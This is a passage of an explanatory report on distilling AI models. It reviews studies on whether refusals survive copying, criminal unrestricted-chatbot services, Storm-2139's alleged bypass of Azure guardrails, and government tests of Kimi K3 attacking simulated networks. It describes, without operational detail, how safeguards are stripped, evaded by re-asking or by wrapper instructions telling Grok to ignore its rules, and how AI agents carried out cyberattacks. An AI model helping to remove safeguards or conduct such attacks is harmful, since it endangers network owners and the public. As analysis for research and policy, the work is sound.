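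Copying may also do less economic damage than developers suggest, and some good. Many distillers pay for the answers they collect, and have to pay again whenever the original improves. Buyers gain from lower prices. A company that uses a billion output tokens a month would pay \$50,000 for Fable and \$15,000 for K3. If competition from K3 led Anthropic to cut Fable's price from \$50 to \$40 per million tokens, a company that stayed with Fable would save \$10,000 a month and Anthropic would lose the same amount. That transfer wouldn't make the economy as a whole poorer, and the lower price might make it richer, because some people would use AI for work that wasn't worth doing at the old price.

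Companies also learn from each other in ways that almost everyone accepts. An open letter quoted by Willison praises a long tradition of "learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". American companies benefit too, as Cursor did when it built its coding model on Kimi K2.5. Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In its own response, it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation but said it had never advocated banning open-weight models.

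For now the evidence favours the less alarming view, since prices have fallen while revenue and investment have continued to rise. But the free-riding argument is about the longer run, so a few quarters of rapid growth can't refute it. It would become much stronger if developers began to cancel research projects or withhold their best models because they expected others to copy them.

Anthropic's new defences may help test whether copying accounted for much of its rivals' progress. If it did, models trained since the defences took effect should fall further behind Claude, especially in coding and the use of software tools, which MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly copied. Researchers would have to check whether the copiers had switched to copying another company's models. To estimate how much money developers lost, they would also need the developers' records of which customers left, what they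 had been paying and which model they chose instead. The choice of model matters because a customer who left for a cheap model built without copying would probably have left anyway.

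## Do guardrails survive when a model is copied?

A copied model does not include the original's system-level safeguards. Stolen weights retain the original's trained refusals, but a model trained only on the original's answers probably won't learn to refuse unless some of those answers are refusals. Training on those answers can even weaken refusals that the copier's base model already had. The copier can also add its own guardrails afterwards, so copied models may vary widely in how much they refuse.

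Kimi K3 loses a system-level safeguard, a filter, when someone other than Moonshot runs it. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested the model on Moonshot's own service, where the filter was active, and on another company's computers, which ran the published weights without it.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can usually train its refusals away, often easily, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It is less obvious what happens to refusals in a behavioural copy, which is made without the original's weights.

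### The medical-model experiment

Jahan and Sun's *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a small test of whether guardrails survive copying. They sent 48,000 ordinary questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical model, then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3 8B on 25,000 of the answers, at an estimated cost of \$12. The training examples contained no refusals.

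They then gave the teacher, the base model and the student 50 harmful prompts on ten subjects, including self-harm, drug misuse and bioterrorism. They measured how often each model gave a real answer instead of declining, and how often LLaMA Guard, an automated safety classifier, labelled the reply unsafe.

| Model | Failed to refuse | Reply labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% |
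| LLaMA-3 8B (base model) | 78% | 46% |
| Student | 94% | 86% |

The teacher's refusals clearly didn't carry over to the student. The teacher declined 43 of the 50 prompts, while the student declined three. But the base model declined only 11 before the training, so most of the student's willingness to answer was already there. The training accounts for at most the difference of eight prompts, or 16 percentage points. Treating the base model's and the student's replies as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 29 points for that difference.

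The results of the two measures are also hard to reconcile. The teacher refused all but seven prompts, yet the classifier labelled 33 of its replies unsafe, so at least 26 replies must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. Either many of the refusals contained harmful material or at least one of the measures is unreliable. By the classifier's labels, the teacher was less safe than the base model, which makes it a poor example of an original model with strong guardrails.

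Jahan and Sun also ran a larger test with 5,000 harmful prompts, which another model wrote by rewording a smaller set. The classifier labelled 65% of the student's replies unsafe, 49% of the teacher's and 48% of the base model's. The student still did worst, but its gap to the base model shrank from 40 percentage points to about 18.

The student wasn't a very close copy either. On one measure of similarity in meaning, its answers to harmless questions scored 0.42 against the teacher's, down from 0.50 for the base model before training. A second measure showed a slight improvement. Jahan and Sun compared the wording and meaning of the answers but didn't check whether they were medically correct, so the experiment is weak evidence that someone can copy a model's skill without its guardrails.

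The most important gap is that Jahan and Sun didn't train LLaMA-3 on the same questions with answers from a source other than Meditron, so they couldn't tell whether the damage came from copying Meditron or from fine-tuning in general. One of their smaller tests points towards fine-tuning. After training on only 1,000 examples from one medical dataset, a student gave unsafe replies to 68% of the 50 prompts, compared with 46% for the base model.

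### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They used three student models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, each paired with a larger teacher from the same model family. Both the teachers and the students had safety training, and the students already refused many harmful requests.

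The researchers trained the students on a public set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the answers that came with the dataset, while distillation also used the teacher's probabilities for each token, which someone copying a model usually can't get through an API.

They also varied the prompt template, which is the format of the training text. A chat template marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, while a plain template does not. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two standard tests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. They tested every model in chat format.

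| Student and test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning, chat format | Distillation, chat format | Distillation, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| LLaMA, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
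| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

Chat-format distillation made all three student models (Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA) less safe on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no teacher model, reduced safety about as much for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Distillation was clearly worse than fine-tuning for LLaMA on HarmBench. Training on harmless data can therefore cause much of the safety loss by itself, and learning from a teacher sometimes adds to it.

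Format mattered a great deal for Gemma. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate refusing with the markers in the chat template, and that thousands of examples in which the model complies could weaken that association. They found a matching change in the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the models' internal numbers. The similarity between Gemma's direction and the original was 0.53 after chat-format distillation and 0.99 after plain-format distillation, where 1 means no change.

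This explanation is incomplete. Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure stayed below 19% when only the student or only the teacher used the chat format, so the large increase occurred only when both used it. The students also learned less with the plain format. Gemma's score for following instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the chat format, but only to 23.6 with the plain one. Someone copying a model to make a useful chatbot would probably choose the chat format.

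### Copying the refusals as well

A student model can also learn from refusals if the collected answers include them, as the early imitations of ChatGPT did to some extent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to copy refusals on purpose in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three open-weight models on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply was unsafe.

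| Student | Unsafe replies before training | After training on all of o1-mini's replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

o1-mini gave unsafe replies to only 3.1% of the test prompts, but training on its replies made Gemma and Qwen significantly less safe. Llama gave slightly more unsafe replies after training, though this could have been chance. Larger student models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points.

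Zhang and colleagues think the content of the replies is part of the reason. Another model classed about a third of them as "boundary" cases, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of declining. A student model may learn from these to discuss such subjects without learning where o1-mini would stop. When the researchers removed the boundary cases, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start, and Gemma's safety fell by less.

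So a copier who wants the original's refusals can get some of them, but needs to choose the examples carefully. The training also made all three student models worse at school-level maths problems, and removing the boundary cases didn't fix this. Llama's score fell from 70% to 63% after training on all the replies, and to 61% after training on only the simple refusals.

In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a model's reasoning. They taught Llama-3-8B to judge when differences between groups of people matter. For example, a Catholic diocese may have good reason to prefer a Catholic director of religious education, but a company hiring a software engineer should ignore ethnicity. They trained Llama on explanations that DeepSeek-Chat wrote for 4,800 questions, and Llama's accuracy rose from 39% to 68%.

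But its explanations became more harmful on 435 of the 1,624 test prompts, or 26.8%. Often the student no longer objected to a harmful assumption it had challenged before the training. DeepSeek-Chat's own explanations had such faults on only 2.0% of prompts, so the student wasn't simply repeating its teacher, but had learned to reason about sensitive subjects without learning to leave out what its teacher would.

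The harm in this experiment was far milder than help with a weapon, and the researchers found no cases in their most extreme category, which includes slurs and threats. Further training on safer explanations cut the number of worsened cases from 435 to 119. The improvement may be smaller on new prompts, because DeepSeek-Chat wrote those explanations for the same test prompts on which the student model had got worse.

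### Traits that do pass from teacher to student

Some traits pass to a student model through text that seems to have nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In their experiment, a teacher model with a particular trait, such as a liking for a certain animal, wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers picked up the trait, even after the researchers had filtered the data. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that this happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

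A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose a small change $\delta$ to the base model's weights produces the teacher. For a given input, let $J$ be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\delta$. If a student starts from the same base, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs changes its weights by

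$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student's weights against the change that made the teacher, whatever the input is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student that starts from different weights, because its table $J$ is different.

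A trait can last through many copies if every copy starts from the same base model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes chains of Qwen2.5-7B models, each trained on the output of the one before. The level of one harmless trait, measured inside the models, faded so slowly that, if the trend continued, it would still be about half the teacher's in the thirtieth generation. But a trait that can be measured inside a model doesn't always show in its behaviour.

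If a company trains its own base model on Claude's answers, the two models don't share a base, so this effect probably wouldn't give the company's model Claude's refusals. The models would share a base if a developer distilled one version of its model into another, or if a thief trained a stolen base model on the answers of the finished model built from it.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, nevertheless found that a broader tendency can pass between different model families. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in order to reach a goal. Both versions answered the same harmless science and reasoning questions, and the researchers used only the correct answers to train student models from three other families or generations.

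The researchers then gave the student models scenarios in which they had to choose between achieving an objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harm in 52% of scenarios after learning from the more careful teacher, and in 28% after learning from the less careful one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 59% and 31%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with two versions of a Mistral model as teachers, the effect was weaker, and it almost vanished for Granite.

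Much of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens in the answers, where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. Leaving these tokens out of the training cut the gap between the two Granite students from 23 points to 10. They were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather", so a person reading the answers would be unlikely to spot the difference.

The students' refusals of harmful requests showed no consistent pattern. But the two Qwen teachers complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of HarmBench requests, so there was almost no difference in refusals for the students to inherit. The result is therefore weak evidence that refusals can't pass in the same way.

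Mansurov and colleagues tested refusals more directly by training teachers to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger, such as a particular number, and to behave normally otherwise. Students that learned from the teachers' text refused only 1.7% of prompts with a trigger, compared with 2.2% for the untrained base models, even though some students had the same base model as their teacher. Students that learned from the teachers' full probabilities refused 20% on average, and up to 85.5% in the strongest case.

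Refusals learned in safety training are also conditional, because they appear when someone asks for something harmful. A model trained only on text answers to harmless questions, collected through an API, is in much the same position as the students that learned almost nothing about the trigger. The comparison isn't exact, since refusing weapons requests is a much broader habit than reacting to one number. Most of the results also come from a single training run. Still, they support the view that commercial copying would usually fail to transfer refusals unless the copier collected examples of them.

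### Guardrails that a rival adds

A developer that trains a model on a rival's answers can still teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards, but doing so takes some skill. Tang and Yen used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In models trained on the unaltered Qwen teacher's answers, this cut the share of HarmBench requests that succeeded from 21% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 9% to 0.5% for Granite. Fine-tuning on examples from a safety dataset instead raised the share to at least 60% for both.

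*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes how the developer can use a separate model that already refuses well as a safety teacher to restore lost refusals. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's safety reasoning still fell short of the teacher, and that larger or more capable teachers didn't always produce safer students.

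Companies that sell openly have reasons to add guardrails, including the need to win business customers, avoid lawsuits and comply with government rules. Some restrictions plainly reflect the developer's home country. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed the model, is unlikely to have copied that pattern from an American one.

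Models from the companies that the US government accuses of distillation differ widely in how often they refuse requests. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports tests by Holistic AI in which more than 99% of responses from both MiniMax M2 and Claude 4.5 were safe, compared with 81% from Kimi K2. Yet in February 2026, Anthropic attributed by far the most copying to MiniMax. On appliedscientific's leaderboard of biology prompts, Moonshot's later Kimi K2.6 refused 95% of requests and DeepSeek's R1 refused none.

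A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The same leaderboard scores each model by subtracting the rate at which it refuses harmless prompts from the rate at which it refuses prompts it should refuse. A perfect model would score 1, and K2.6 scored only 0.09 because it refused nearly everything. Refusal rates also varied with how the researchers framed the requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), the paper on these prompts, reports a range of 0% to 31% for R1 and under 1% to 87% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

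A model can also refuse in one setting and not in another. In *K2-Horizon*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused 72% of 194 openly malicious requests to act as an agent, and Kimi K3 refused 70%. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Forkast reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking in a joint UK and US test.

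An independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, published in 2026, found that it refused less often than comparable American models. That fits Anthropic's claim that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. But Moonshot could also have chosen to train the model to refuse less, whether or not any copying took place. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train the same base model with and without Claude's answers, give both versions the same safety training, and compare what they refuse.

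## Who runs AI agents without guardrails, and what can those agents do?

Since 2023, criminals have been able to buy AI services advertised as refusing no requests. When researchers have identified the model behind such a service, it has been an open-weight model or a commercial one the seller accessed through an account, not a stolen frontier model. Most of these services are chatbots, which write text or code for a person to use. An agent that carries out an attack by itself is harder to build, but open-weight models are now good enough for simple cases. In a government test in July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on an undefended company network in one of ten attempts.

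### The market since WormGPT

WormGPT was the first of these services to become widely known. Its developer released it on Hack Forums in June 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks, traces it to GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI published in 2021. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, which take up 12 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it could run on a good gaming computer. Customers paid €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation cost about €5,000.

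WormGPT lasted about two months. It closed on 8 August 2023, the same day the journalist Brian Krebs published the name of the person behind it, and its developers blamed the media attention. Other sellers then took over the name, which hackers now use for almost any unrestricted chatbot. One later WormGPT had a channel of about 7,500 members on the messaging app Telegram, though they were not necessarily paying customers.

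Most buyers seem to want help with ordinary fraud. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by another security company, describes customers who use these tools to write phishing messages and scam scripts, translate their messages to victims, forge documents, fix code and search through stolen files. Beginners are sold cheap services, and more specialised systems can cost thousands of dollars. Rapid7 found that attackers were adopting fully autonomous hacking more slowly than many had expected.

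Two services that researchers examined in the summer of 2026 cost less than \$100 a month. Kriminal.ai, which anyone can find through Google, offers a free version and subscriptions of up to \$99 a month. A subscriber who reaches the advertised message limit pays five to seven cents per message. Luciferus, which a seller advertised on the hacking forum Exploit in August, costs \$35 to \$75 a month according to the advertisement and \$22 to \$47 according to its website. FraudGPT cost a few hundred dollars a month when it appeared in 2023, so prices may have fallen, but Rapid7 warns that they change constantly.

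Nobody has measured how much of this market is fraudulent. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands as short-lived, relabelled versions of public models and some as outright scams, but found that others answer requests that ordinary chatbots refuse. When researchers at the security company Sophos asked Luciferus for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, it produced the code. They didn't run the code, so their test doesn't show whether it works.

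Sellers may also exaggerate how many customers they have. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* reports that Kriminal's website advertised over 2,300 active users and over 18,400 messages. The security company ThreatDown, which investigated the site, pointed out that its operators could display any numbers they liked. Even if the numbers are real, they average only about eight messages per user.

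### Which models the services use

Simonovich bought access to two newer versions of WormGPT, which sellers had advertised in October 2024 and February 2025. One passed its customers' messages to Grok, xAI's commercial model, along with instructions to ignore Grok's rules. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

Kriminal told customers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown found that the site's code named Grok as the main model, and the chatbot also identified itself as Grok when asked. The code listed Claude for long documents but didn't show how Kriminal had access to it, and the chatbot didn't confirm that it used Claude.

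The seller of Luciferus claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't verify this and thought, with low confidence, that the service used a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*).

| Service | Model behind it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT advertised in February 2025 | Grok | The chatbot's answers and its operator's hidden instructions |
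| WormGPT advertised in October 2024 | Mixtral | The operator's hidden instructions, and technical details that match Mixtral |
| Kriminal.ai | Grok, possibly with Claude and others | The site's code and the chatbot's answers for Grok; the code alone for Claude |
| Luciferus | Possibly Qwen | A low-confidence assessment by Sophos |

A chatbot's answer about which model it is provides weak evidence, since some Chinese models answer "Claude". The operator's instructions are better evidence, because an operator has little reason to mention a model that the service doesn't use. Rapid7's broader survey also supports the pattern, since it found that most sellers relied on modified open-weight models, commercial models or stolen accounts instead of building their own.

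Hardware costs help explain this. A model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator. Renting one at an assumed \$3 an hour costs about \$26,000 a year, which 63 customers paying \$35 a month would cover. Running Kimi K3 on three servers would cost about \$630,000 a year, which 700 customers paying \$75 a month would cover. A seller who uses stolen accounts needs no accelerators.

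Someone could still be using a stolen frontier model privately. They would risk exposure by selling cheap subscriptions to it on a public forum, so a search of the criminal market would probably not find it.

### Storm-2139

The best-documented case of misused accounts involves a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using stolen API keys (codes that give a customer's software access to a paid account) to reach several companies' AI services. One was Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models.

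Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted it and sold access, and users. Reselling access normally leaves a model's guardrails in place, but Microsoft alleges that this network's software also bypassed them. Users allegedly made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) also describes three users who apparently broke no content rules once they had access, so enforcing a ban on harmful images would not have identified everyone involved.

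Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. By 10 January 2025 a judge had authorised the company to seize a website that the group depended on, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Some members then blamed each other in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, while others published the lawyers' personal details. The sender of one email claimed that a resale service had more than 3,500 users, but may have wanted to harm a rival.

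In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft (2025) wrote in its *Digital Defense Report* that it had referred the case to US, British and European law enforcement in March. No arrest or final judgment appears to have been announced since, and the four don't appear to have answered the allegations publicly.

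The seizure disrupted one group but didn't end the trade. Rapid7 still found stolen AI accounts for sale on criminal forums in 2026, and it considers them more dangerous than many earlier kinds of stolen login. A thief gets to use a capable model at the victim's expense, and may also get the files and conversations stored in the account.

Storm-2139 used stolen accounts to make images, but a stolen account can also run an agent. If the provider notices the theft, it can cut the agent off by cancelling the key.

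### How well Kimi K3 attacked a simulated network

In July 2026 the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. In the longer of their two tests, an agent started with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 computers and had to complete a 32-step attack. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of an attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model from June, reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models completed it six and seven times.

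One success in ten is a rough measurement. The 95% confidence interval for K3's true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^n,$$

which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. In a real network, a failed attempt could alert the defenders and make the next one harder. An attacker who doesn't care which company is the victim could avoid this problem by trying a different network each time.

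Computing costs are unlikely to stop such an attacker. UK AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the same simulation cost \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about \$85.

The other test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets toward turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target's machine, while the best US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3 may still be able to do so occasionally, since a model with a 7% success rate would fail all 41 tasks about one time in 20.

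K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show how much help an ordinary customer could get from those models. The public version of Claude Fable 5, for example, has classifiers that block offensive hacking. A criminal with an ordinary Fable account might get less help with an attack than one using K3, even though Fable is much better at hacking.

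The simulation was also easier to attack than many real networks. It had no defenders or security software, it didn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers had made sure an attack could succeed. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to. Many small organisations may fit that description, but the test provides little evidence about whether K3 could attack a bank with a security team.

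### A stronger open-weight model a month later

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained the model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

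These are Z.ai's own figures, so they may not be directly comparable with K3's 32%. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 also turned known browser flaws into working attacks in 12% of attempts. After Anthropic removed the model's safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

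Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks of access to GLM-5.3 before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model has 320 billion parameters, which take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits each. It therefore fits on one server of eight accelerators, which would cost about \$24 an hour to rent at the same assumed rate, a third of the price of running K3.

People soon published versions with the refusals removed. In early October, Hugging Face took down one that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking, but others stayed up. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 models on the site in July labeled as having their safeguards removed. Many are probably small or near-duplicates, so the count doesn't show how many could carry out an attack.

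Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model with its refusals removed wasn't necessarily designed for either purpose. Security workers may need a model that will analyse malware, and novelists may want one that will write a violent scene. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he worries that a public site lets everyone else get models with the safeguards already removed.

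### How far open-weight models are behind

Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The table combines measurements from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI's index of general ability.

| What was compared | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Gap |
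|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks, UK test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, UK test | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack, UK test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability, US test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability, US test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI index since January 2026 | Best available | Best available | 4 months on average |

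UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking ability for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed since, although the evidence covers only a few models. It also varies by task. In the simulated network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

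Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one should match the hacking ability of these two models between October 2026 and January 2027. In August, according to Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 already matched them at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting those flaws.

That forecast could easily be wrong. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has ever recorded, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warns that the gap it measured can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. Developers could also keep the weights of their strongest hacking models private, which would lengthen the gap.

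UK AISI treats the delay as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Anyone holding stolen weights would avoid that delay. An attacker who steals a frontier model instead of downloading an open-weight one therefore mainly gains a head start of several months, during which defenders might not know they need to hurry.

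### What an operator's own hardware changes

An agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. If the model runs on a provider's service, every turn of the loop passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can look for signs of an attack and intervene.

In 2025, Anthropic found what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It banned the accounts and notified victims. Claude had already carried out much of the attack by then, so Anthropic's ability to see the traffic limited the damage but didn't prevent it. Anthropic says it has since developed better classifiers to flag such activity.

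If the operator runs the model on their own machines, the developer can't see how it is used, ban the operator, add a classifier later, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than expected. The operator can usually remove the model's trained refusals too, but may not need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but asking again was enough to get around the refusals.

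One of the two newer versions of WormGPT uses xAI's Grok, and the other uses Mistral's Mixtral. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* explains that xAI could look for the instructions that the Grok version sends and cancel its access, though the operator could then change the instructions and come back. Mistral can't do this, because a seller can run Mixtral without contacting the company. Sophos makes a similar point about Luciferus, noting that a provider can block a method of getting around ChatGPT's refusals, but a seller with their own unrestricted model can keep offering the same product.

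Security software on the victim's network can still detect a self-hosted agent's actions, and the police can seize the machines it runs on. If the operator rents those machines, the cloud company can shut them down, but it usually has little reason to inspect what a paying customer is running.

Operators also have to accept an older or weaker model, pay for the hardware and keep the system working. Most of them probably have lawful reasons for doing so, such as keeping medical or business data private or making sure that a provider can't change the model they depend on. But the lack of oversight that protects a hospital's records also protects criminals, and a developer that publishes weights can't restrict that protection to lawful users.

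### Attacks that used open-weight models

Documented attacks with self-hosted models are rare. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug that used a Qwen model to generate commands to run on infected machines. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. The model was open-weight, but the attackers used it through Hugging Face's online service, so someone could still have cut off their access.

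A month later the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, ransomware that used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b without connecting to OpenAI's servers. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. It showed that such an attack was feasible, but it had no known victims.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an October 2026 case in which an agent takes over AI models whose owners have left them exposed on the internet. The attackers use these models to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. Because no AI company is watching the traffic, they get most of the benefits of self-hosting, and they don't pay for hardware. They can lose access if an owner notices and secures the machine.

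There may be so few cases because criminals have little need for self-hosted agents. A stolen account gives them a better model for less money and effort, and much of what they want done is writing and translation, which doesn't require an agent.

Investigators may also be missing agents that criminals host themselves. Anthropic could describe the 2025 attacks in detail because it had the agent's traffic. The victim of a self-hosted agent sees only break-in attempts, which may look the same whether a person or a model chose each step. Investigators would usually need to capture the attackers' software or servers to tell the difference, so the number of published cases probably reflects what providers can see more than how often criminals run their own agents.

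## How does copying affect the rivalry between the United States and China?

The US government restricts China's access to advanced AI chips to slow its AI developers. Distillation weakens these controls, because Chinese developers can train on answers from models that American companies built with chips China can't freely buy. Nobody has measured how much it weakens them. The controls still limit developers who copy, because training a strong base model takes far more computing power than copying does.

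### How copying could get around chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it announced further limits on 16 November 2026. *Adversarial Distillation*, published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case that distillation undermines this policy.

A model's abilities depend heavily on the computing power used to train it, so a developer with fewer chips should end up with a weaker model. But a developer can get some of the benefit of another model's training by copying its answers. For example, a model may need thousands of failed attempts in reinforcement learning before it can solve a certain kind of programming problem, and a copier who buys the finished solution doesn't have to repeat those attempts.

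CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has trained on American outputs and published its weights, other Chinese developers can learn from that model without contacting an American company. It also notes that American servers generate the copied text, which frees the copier's own chips for other work.

That last saving is small. Generating a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter. Suppose a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 wrote 400 billion tokens, the highest estimate for what DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected from Claude. This would take

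$$2 \times (1.04 \times 10^{11}) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \approx 8.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}.$$

Training the same model on an assumed 30 trillion tokens would take about $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or more than 200 times as many. The copier gains much more if no Chinese model could have written equally good text, because it would otherwise have to build one that could.

### How good is CNAS's evidence?

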